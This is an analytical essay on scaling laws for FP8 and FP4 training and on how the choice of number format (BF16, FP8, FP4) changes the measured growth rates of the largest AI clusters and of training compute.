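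Kumar and colleagues also assume that cost is proportional to the number of bits, so that P-bit training is 16/P times as fast as 16-bit training. The best precision is the one with the highest product of speed and value. Their fitted version adds an offset to each exponent. With those offsets and their published constants, the products are:

| Bits | Value (N_eff/N) | Assumed speed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
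| 16 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 2.67 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 4 | 0.76 |

This reproduces their conclusion that 7 to 8 bits is best. It also shows why they concluded that the best precision doesn't depend on the compute budget, since neither factor changes with the size of the run. But if developers fix the model's size in advance and keep adding data, the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute.

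The experiments differ from real FP8 and FP4 training, and the differences matter most at 4 bits. Kumar and colleagues simulated integer formats, used one scale for each matrix of activations, and rounded only in the forward pass. They also checked the law with floating-point formats on models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. The best precision was still near 7 to 8 bits, but at 4 bits the floating-point models did better than the integer fit predicted. Kumar and colleagues present the trends as suggestive and don't recommend using their numerical constants elsewhere.

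*QuEST* (2025) also applies a multiplier to the parameter count but fits a separate value for each precision. Its better rounding of weights and activations moved the best precision from 7–8 bits to about 4, which shows how much the best precision depends on the rounding method.

### Exponent bits, mantissa bits and block size

Kumar and colleagues count total bits, so their law can't distinguish MXFP4 from NVFP4. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), from researchers at Tencent and several universities, separates the parts of a number format:

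L = n/N^α + d/D^β + ε + (D^β/N^α) × log₂B / (γ(X + 0.5)^δ (M + 0.5)^ν)

Here X is the number of exponent bits, M is the number of mantissa bits, and B is the number of values that share a scale. All the other letters except N and D are fitted constants, and this γ is unrelated to the one in the conversion formula. The last term is the penalty for low precision. The team fitted the law to 366 runs with 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens, then checked it on two models with 1.2 billion parameters.

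Shortening the blocks from 32 values in MXFP4 to 16 in NVFP4 lowers log₂B from 5 to 4, which should cut the penalty by 20%. In Nvidia's comparison, the loss gap was 40% smaller with NVFP4. The law assumes a high-precision scale in both cases, so the rest of the improvement may come from NVFP4's finer scale factors.

The penalty grows with the amount of data, because D appears in its numerator. For any low-precision format, the law therefore has a critical data size beyond which more training makes the model worse. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

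D_crit = (d × N^α × γ(X + 0.5)^δ (M + 0.5)^ν / log₂B)^(1/(2β))

so larger models, wider formats and shorter blocks all push the limit further out. The team estimates that the most cost-effective precision lies between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of compute and rises as compute grows.

A serious limitation is that the law covers the rounding of only three of the six inputs to the three matrix multiplications. The team tested all six and kept the three whose rounding did the least damage: the weights in both passes and the activations used for the weight gradients. The other input to each multiplication stayed in high precision. Current chips need both inputs in the narrow format to run at full speed, so these runs would not have been faster on real hardware. The law leaves out the rounding of gradients and forward activations, which did more harm in the team's own tests.

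### *Quartet*: parameter efficiency and data efficiency

Castro and colleagues, most of them at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, rounded both inputs of all three multiplications to MXFP4. They gave each pass its own factor:

L = (A/(N × eff_N)^α + B/(D × eff_D)^β)^c + E

The parameter efficiency, eff_N, depends on the format of the forward pass, and the data efficiency, eff_D, depends on the format of the backward pass. Both equal 1 at full precision. Kumar and colleagues had tried a form with separate factors for parameters and data, which fitted held-out runs slightly better than effective parameters alone, but they preferred the simpler law.

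*Quartet*'s main experiments used models with 30 to 200 million parameters and 25 to 800 tokens per parameter. The fitted efficiencies show why the two passes need different rounding. In the forward pass, stochastic rounding had a parameter efficiency of 0.44, while *QuEST*'s error-minimising rounding reached 0.65. In the backward pass, *QuEST*'s rounding had a data efficiency of 0.18 on long runs, because its small errors are biased and accumulate, while stochastic rounding reached 0.85. The full method uses *QuEST*'s rounding in the forward pass and stochastic rounding in the backward pass, after a Hadamard transform, and has a parameter efficiency of 0.64 and a data efficiency of 0.94.

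An FP4 run with N parameters and D tokens reaches the same loss as a full-precision run with 0.64N parameters and 0.94D tokens, so its BF16-equivalent compute is 0.64 × 0.94 = 0.60 of the operations it performs. Castro and colleagues treat FP8 as lossless, so the same fraction holds if the comparison run uses FP8 instead of BF16.

With a fraction of 0.60, the net gain is 1.20 if FP4 is twice as fast as FP8. In tests on an RTX 5090, individual layers ran up to 1.8 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8 and 2.6 times as fast as in BF16, which would give net gains of up to 1.08 and 1.56. But those timings omit much of the work that slows a full training run. Nvidia's end-to-end speedup of 1.59 over BF16 gives a net gain of 0.95, slightly worse than BF16.

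Castro and colleagues conclude that FP4 would have been the best choice for models such as Llama 3. In their comparison, a developer can use FP4's faster arithmetic to train a larger model. A model with twice as many parameters would take as long to train in FP4 as the original would in FP8, and it would behave like a model with 1.28 times the original's parameters and 0.94 times its data. This is a good trade for a model already trained on a lot of data per parameter, as Llama 3 was, but a worse one when data is the main constraint.

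### How the predictions compare with later runs

Kumar and colleagues' scaling law gives 4-bit training a value of only 0.19 of its raw operation count, which is too low for the methods that followed. By the Chinchilla fit, that value implies a gap of about 4.5% at a loss of 2.0. The early FP4 method that kept its gradients in BF16 had a similar gap, 4.8% at 7 billion parameters, but Nvidia's recipes and the Intel-Technion work had gaps of at most 1.8%, apart from 2.5% for MXFP4. At 8 bits, the law's value of 0.83 implies a gap of about 0.45%, while the large FP8 tests stayed within 0.25%. Block scaling and Hadamard transforms, which the law doesn't cover, probably explain much of the difference. The law's general claim that 8-bit training uses compute more efficiently than 16-bit training has held up well.

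*Quartet*'s 0.60 comes closer. At a loss of 2.0, it lies between the 0.55 for Nvidia's 2025 recipe on an 8-billion-parameter model and the 0.72 for the newer Mosaic recipe on the 30-billion-parameter one. The match is partly luck, since both Nvidia recipes kept about 15% of the network in BF16, while *Quartet* kept none of the linear layers in it. *Quartet*'s 7-billion-parameter model did worse than its scaling law predicted. Its perplexity was 17.77, compared with 16.40 in BF16, a gap of 2.9% in loss. By *Quartet*'s fit, that run was equivalent to about half its raw operation count in 16-bit compute.

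No large FP4 run has shown extra data making a model worse. Nvidia trained its 12-billion-parameter model on more than 800 tokens per parameter, and the loss was still falling. However, some evidence suggests that the penalty grows with data. When Agrusa and colleagues tested training with every layer in NVFP4, the gap to BF16 widened throughout training, whichever rounding method they used in the backward pass. The widening may reflect a penalty that grows with data, or the instability that made one of their models diverge.

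The laws disagree most about what happens as runs grow. In the laws of Kumar et al. and Castro et al., a low-precision run's 16-bit-equivalent compute is the same fraction of its raw operation count at every scale, so the percentage gap in loss must shrink as runs grow. If that fraction is 0.60, the Chinchilla fit gives a gap of 1.3% at a loss of 2.0 and 0.9% at a loss of 1.9. A smaller gap in a larger model therefore doesn't prove that rounding wastes a smaller share of compute.

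Under the floating-point law, by contrast, D^β/N^α stays the same if parameters and data grow in the best proportion, so the penalty stays constant in absolute terms while the remaining loss shrinks. With a penalty of 0.02, a run that reaches a loss of 2.0 would have a 16-bit-equivalent compute of 0.67 times its raw operation count. For a run with 12.5 times more compute, the factor would fall to 0.55.

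Nvidia's two mixture-of-experts models offer a weak test. The larger one used about 2.7 times as much compute, and Nvidia put its gap below 0.6% and the smaller one's below 1%. If the fraction were constant, a 1% gap would have shrunk only to about 0.9%. The figures fit a constant or rising fraction better than a constant penalty, but they are upper limits, and the true gaps could be much closer together. Theory can't yet settle the question either. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), which begins to derive low-precision scaling laws mathematically for a much simpler kind of model, describes the understanding of them as still mostly empirical.

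## How the counting rule changes the growth rate

Until early 2025, the number format made little difference to the measured growth of the largest AI clusters, but with Blackwell it makes a large difference. Between March 2025 and August 2026, the quoted capacity of the biggest known Nvidia cluster grew about 3.3× a year when measured in BF16 or FP8, and between 5× and 7× a year when measured in the fastest format available at each date.

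### Leading clusters from 2019 to March 2025

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) fitted growth rates to 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. They summed the dense peak speeds of each system's chips, so their trend describes quoted capacity.

The team had to choose a number format because the usual one for training changed during the period, from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8. They decided against the fastest format because it would overstate the performance of clusters from the early 2020s, whose chips had 8-bit modes that few developers then used for training. A forecast based on it would also assume that developers will keep moving to shorter formats, which the team was unwilling to claim. They used 16-bit speeds, which they had for 92% of the systems, and acknowledged that this leaves out companies' gains from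 lower precision.

They also published the growth rates under the other rules. The table gives yearly growth factors, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Systems | Format | Total capacity | Number of chips | Speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading | 16-bit | 2.54 (2.35–2.74) | 1.60 (1.45–1.78) | 1.60 (1.49–1.71) |
| All leading | 8-bit (from July 2021) | 2.60 (2.31–2.93) | 1.69 (1.47–1.94) | 1.54 (1.42–1.67) |
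| All leading | Fastest of 32, 16 and 8 bits | 2.55 (2.34–2.78) | 1.46 (1.29–1.64) | 1.77 (1.62–1.94) |
| Company-owned | 16-bit | 2.69 (2.47–2.92) | 1.82 (1.66–2.00) | 1.50 (1.44–1.57) |
| Company-owned | 8-bit (from July 2021) | 3.17 (2.78–3.61) | 2.14 (1.85–2.47) | 1.48 (1.36–1.61) |
| Company-owned | Fastest of 32, 16 and 8 bits | 3.00 (2.76–3.27) | 1.83 (1.65–2.03) | 1.65 (1.55–1.76) |

For all leading systems, the three totals differ by much less than their uncertainty, though this agreement is partly a coincidence. Speed per chip grew faster in the fastest format, but slower growth in the number of chips cancelled this out. The number of chips in a cluster doesn't depend on the number format, yet it grew 1.60× a year in the 16-bit row and 1.46× in the fastest-format row. The rows must cover somewhat different systems, probably because each rule produces its own top ten.

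The company-owned systems allow a cleaner comparison because the number of chips grew almost equally under the 16-bit and fastest-format rules. Total capacity grew 3.00× a year in the fastest format and 2.69× at 16 bits. The intervals overlap, and if the two fits were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time. For speed per chip, the chance is about 4%. The fits share many of the same systems, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the evidence for a difference stronger than these percentages suggest.

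A change in hardware also explains the difference. The V100s that dominated in 2019 did matrix arithmetic fastest in 16 bits, while the H100s that dominated in 2025 are twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. A doubling over 6.2 years is a factor of 1.12 a year, and 2.69 × 1.12 = 3.01, almost exactly the published 3.00.

The extra growth in the 8-bit series, which grew 3.17×, came from companies buying more chips. Speed per chip grew no faster than at 16 bits, and the series starts two and a half years later than the others, so its faster growth is not evidence that the number format had an effect.

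A footnote in the survey gives the 16-bit speed of Summit, the leading system of 2019, as 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which appears to be ten times too high. Summit had 27,648 V100s at 125 trillion FLOP/s each, or 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in total. Only the lower figure fits the survey's statement that xAI's Colossus, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, was over 50 times as fast.

Growth calculated from those two systems alone is 1.3× a year with the footnote's figure and 1.9× with the corrected one. Even 1.9× is well below the fitted 2.54×, because Summit was unusually large for its time. The choice of starting point therefore affected the calculated growth rate more than the number format did in these years.

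### From Colossus to Colossus 2

Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts Colossus's successor at the 8-bit speed of 1.112 million H100s in August 2026, and estimates that it uses B200s and B300s. Each of these GPUs has 2.3 times the FP8 speed of an H100, so the estimate implies about 490,000 of them, or 440,000 using Nvidia's slightly higher rating for the rack versions.

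The BF16 and FP8 capacities can be calculated from the H100 figure without a chip count. The FP4 capacity depends on how many of the GPUs are B300s, so the table shows both extremes. Speeds are in FLOP/s, and the period is 1.45 years.

| Format | Colossus | Colossus 2 | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.6× | 3.3× |
| FP8 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 5.6× | 3.3× |
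| Fastest at each date, if all B200s | 4.0 × 10²⁰ (FP8) | 4.4 × 10²¹ (FP4) | 11× | 5.3× |
| Fastest at each date, if all B300s | 4.0 × 10²⁰ (FP8) | 6.6 × 10²¹ (FP4) | 17× | 7.0× |

BF16 and FP8 give the same growth because both chip generations run FP8 at twice their BF16 speed. The last two rows are higher by a factor of two or three, which is the ratio of FP4 to FP8 speed on the two chips. Comparing Colossus in BF16 with Colossus 2 in FP4 would give a growth rate of 8.5× to 11× a year, but part of that growth is the speedup from FP8, which Colossus already had.

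A cluster without Nvidia chips gives a different result. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts Amazon's data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026, which matches Amazon's claim. At the document's rate of 1.5 Trainium2s per H100, that is equivalent to about 670,000 H100s. Epoch AI's later record of the largest data centers gives New Carlisle the equivalent of 690,000 H100s in March 2026, compared with 200,000 for Colossus in February 2025, so capacity at the largest site grew 3.1× a year.

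Trainium2 has no FP4 mode, so the fastest-format rule gives New Carlisle the same 3.1×. Under that rule, the measured growth of the largest cluster depends partly on whether it uses Nvidia or Amazon chips.

Two data points are a weak basis for any trend. If the same 8-bit record starts in August 2024, when the largest site had 80,000 H100-equivalents, growth to Colossus 2 is 13.9-fold in two years, or 3.7× a year. Starting from Colossus gives 3.3× a year, a difference much smaller than the effect of counting FP4.

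### A switch of format is a single step

Suppose that capacity in a fixed format grows by a factor g each year. Over T years, developers also switch to a format that makes each chip k times as fast. Capacity then grows by g^T × k over the whole period, so the yearly growth is

g × k^(1/T)

Once everyone has switched, growth returns to g. The table gives k^(1/T) for moving from BF16 to FP4, using the speed Nvidia quotes for a B200, the gain it measured on 8-billion-parameter models, and the gain its benchmark results suggest for a 405-billion-parameter model.

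| Speedup from the switch | Over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× (quoted) | 2.00 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| 2.4× (estimated, large model) | 1.55 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| 1.59× (measured, small model) | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

If g is 2.7, close to the 16-bit trend for company systems, a quoted fourfold speedup over two years raises growth to 5.4× a year. The measured speedup of 1.59× raises it to 3.4×. Capacity would appear to double every five months in the first case and every seven months in the second, even though the developer bought the same chips in both. Correcting for the higher loss of FP4 models would lower the 3.4× figure further.

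The step should also be measured from the format that developers were already using. In Nvidia's small-model test, FP4 was only 1.20 times as fast as FP8, which adds about 10% a year when spread over two years. Applying 1.59× to a company that had already trained in FP8 would count its gain from FP8 twice.

How quickly developers adopt a format affects the growth rate as much as the size of the gain does. FP16 and BF16 took up to five years to become the default, and a fourfold gain spread over five years adds 32% a year instead of doubling the rate. The largest developers may switch much faster than average, so a chart of the biggest clusters or training runs could show a sharper rise than a chart of the whole industry.

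Analysts usually fit a line to many data points instead of comparing the first with the last. The date of the switch then affects the result. If the data points are evenly spaced and everyone switches at once, an ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithm of capacity multiplies yearly growth by

k^(6a(1 − a)/T)

where T is now the length of the whole series and a is the fraction of it that comes before the switch. In a six-year series, comparing the endpoints turns a fourfold step into a factor of 1.26 a year. The fitted line gives 1.41 if the switch came halfway through, but only 1.13 if it came in the last tenth. A recent switch therefore barely changes a long trend at first. Its effect on the fitted rate keeps rising for several years as new data points arrive, although nobody is gaining anything more from the format.

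### Why the step can't continue below 4 bits

Extrapolating a growth rate that includes gains from a switch to shorter formats assumes that similar switches will follow. Pilz and colleagues extended their trends to June 2030, when the leading cluster would reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at the 16-bit growth rate. Using the 3.00× growth of company systems instead of 2.69× would assume a further 1.8-fold gain from shorter formats by then. FP4 on Blackwell has already provided a gain of that size in quoted speed.

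Extrapolating the 7.0× growth from Colossus to Colossus 2 would be far worse. The change in number format contributes a factor of 3^(1/1.45), or 2.1× a year, to that growth. Between August 2026 and June 2030, this factor would compound to another 18-fold gain. If speed rose in proportion to the reduction in bits, reaching 18 times the FP4 speed would require less than a quarter of a bit per number.

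After FP4, the number of bits can be halved only twice more, to 2 and then 1. A 2-bit number with a sign bit has only two magnitudes, such as 0 and 1, while FP4 has eight. A 1-bit number can record only the sign. Training with every layer in FP4 has already caused a large model to diverge, and the best FP4 recipes keep about 15% of the network in BF16.

Memory use would also fall by less than half. A 2-bit format with an 8-bit scale for every 16 values would take 2.5 bits per number, 44% less than NVFP4's 4.5 bits.

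Even a 2-bit format that trained perfectly would bring a smaller speedup than FP4 did, because the multiplications already take up less of the running time. If it ran them eight times as fast as BF16, then by Amdahl's law the 405-billion-parameter model would train about 3.1 times as fast as in BF16, compared with 2.4 times in FP4. That is a further gain of 30% over FP4. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the further gain would be 11%.

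Chip makers can still speed up FP4 without using fewer bits. Nvidia made it 50% faster between the GB200 and GB300 and plans a larger increase for Rubin. But owners get these gains only by buying new chips, and the size of the gains depends on how much silicon and power the maker devotes to FP4. The gains belong in a forecast of hardware progress and don't justify assuming that the number of bits will halve again.

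### Cluster capacity and training runs

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These are raw counts of the operations in actual runs, so a faster, low-precision format affects them only if the developer trains a larger model or uses more tokens.

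For example, a cluster like Colossus would take 73 days to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 at 40% of peak. If FP8 makes training 1.5 times as fast, the same run takes 49 days, and its position on a chart of training compute doesn't change. If the developer keeps the cluster busy for the full 73 days, the run grows to 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chart of capacity in the fastest format would show the cluster at twice its BF16 capacity, whether or not the developer used FP8.

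The trend in compute per training run needs no extra factor for FP8 or FP4, because any extra training that low precision made possible is already reflected in the parameter and token counts. Multiplying by the speedup would count it twice. The exception is a run whose compute an outsider estimated from the number of chips and the training time while assuming the wrong number format.

Pilz and colleagues compared the growth in training runs' compute with the growth in company clusters' performance. An earlier analysis had found that the compute of the largest runs grew 4.2× a year from 2018 to 2024 (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×). Training runs also lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year. Cluster performance in the fastest format grew 3.0× a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2, which matches the growth of the runs. But the 16-bit growth rate gives a product of 3.8, which is also inside the interval, so the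 comparison can't show whether developers were using the 8-bit speed of their chips.

They also estimated the peak speed that each run needed by dividing its operations by its duration and an assumed utilization of 40%. The required speed grew 3.4× a year, compared with 3.0× for company clusters, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). They compared the required speed with that of the fastest format because Epoch AI's data on models did not record each run's format.

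Assuming that every run reached 40% of peak speed is a problem if developers changed formats, because FP8 runs have typically reached a smaller share of the FP8 peak, such as 19% for DeepSeek-V3. If the last runs in the series used FP8 at about 20% of peak, they needed clusters with twice the quoted speed the method estimates, and the required speed would have grown up to 3.8× a year. This is an upper limit, because some of the largest recent runs probably still used BF16, but it suggests that runs may have outgrown clusters by more than the survey found.

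The compute used in the largest runs can grow faster than the speed of the largest clusters for some time, because the largest company clusters had about ten times the speed that the largest runs needed. A developer can increase a run's compute by using more of an existing cluster or by training for longer. Faster growth in runs than in clusters is therefore not evidence that developers have switched to lower precision.

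### Which format an H100-equivalent uses

Epoch AI states most of its current capacity figures in H100-equivalents, which *AI Chip Sales* defines as a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed, in FP8 or INT8, divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI chose 8-bit speed because it understands that major labs now widely use 8-bit formats for both training and inference. It says the choice usually doesn't matter, since peak speed tends to double when the number of bits halves.

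That has been true of most chips, but it is less true of Nvidia's newest ones. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s by 8-bit speed but 3.8 by speed × bits, the measure in US export rules, because that measure includes its extra FP4 speed. A Rubin GPU counts as 8.8 H100s by either measure, but only 4.0 by BF16 speed.

Blackwell's FP4 speed has no effect on Epoch AI's capacity series. According to Epoch AI's home page, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. This growth comes from more chips and higher 8-bit speeds.

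Data from another Epoch AI series show how much FP4 would add. Each quarter, the series reports spending on each chip and the chip's performance per dollar, with performance measured as speed × bits. Multiplying spending by performance per dollar gives the capacity sold. Dividing the GB300's figure by 1.5 then removes its extra FP4 speed. Alternatively, both Blackwell chips can be rated at their full FP4 speed.

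| Rule | Growth in capacity sold, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 2.7× |
| Speed × bits | 3.1× |
| Fastest format on the GB200 and GB300 | 4.7× |

These rough calculations use Epoch AI's ratings for other makers' chips. The first result agrees with the 2.7× growth in newly installed compute that Epoch AI reports for 2025. Counting every FP4 operation in full would give 4.7× growth for the same sales.

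The counting rule also changes the trend in performance per dollar. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 when performance is measured as speed × bits. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed and repeating the fit lowers this to about 40%, still within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The change also lowers the GB300's performance per dollar in late 2025, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, from 2.33 to 1.55, below the GB200's unchanged 1.76. The GB300 cost more than the GB200 but gave no extra arithmetic speed to buyers who never use FP4.

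Several of Epoch AI's growth rates also measure different quantities. The 2.5× rate is for the capacity added each quarter, while Epoch AI reports that the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. Both rates use H100-equivalents, so number formats don't explain the difference between them.

Using 8-bit speeds has a larger effect on comparisons between countries. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no published INT8 speed, so You and colleagues assume it is about twice the 16-bit speed. On that assumption, the 910Cs produced in 2025 are equivalent to 460,000 H100s. If the chip were no faster at 8-bit than at 16-bit arithmetic, they would be equivalent to half as many.

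Pilz and colleagues used a similar unit, but counted chips without an 8-bit speed at their 16-bit speed. Their data contain 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s of 16-bit capacity in China, equal to about 190,000 H100s at 16 bits, but they report it as 110,000 H100-equivalents. The American total falls much less, from 920,000 to 850,000, probably because their data include no 8-bit speed for many Chinese systems. The American lead therefore rises from about 5-fold to almost 8-fold for the same hardware.

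The counting rule will affect Epoch AI's series more when Rubin arrives in volume. Nvidia has started shipping the chip but had not recorded any sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. Replacing a GB300 with a Rubin GPU multiplies capacity by 3.5 at 8 bits but only by 1.6 in BF16. H100-equivalents would include the full 8-bit gain, although they left out the gain from FP4 on Blackwell. If Nvidia shipped the same number of GPUs but moved entirely from GB300 to Rubin over two years, capacity would grow 1.87× a year in H100-equivalents and 1.26× in BF16.
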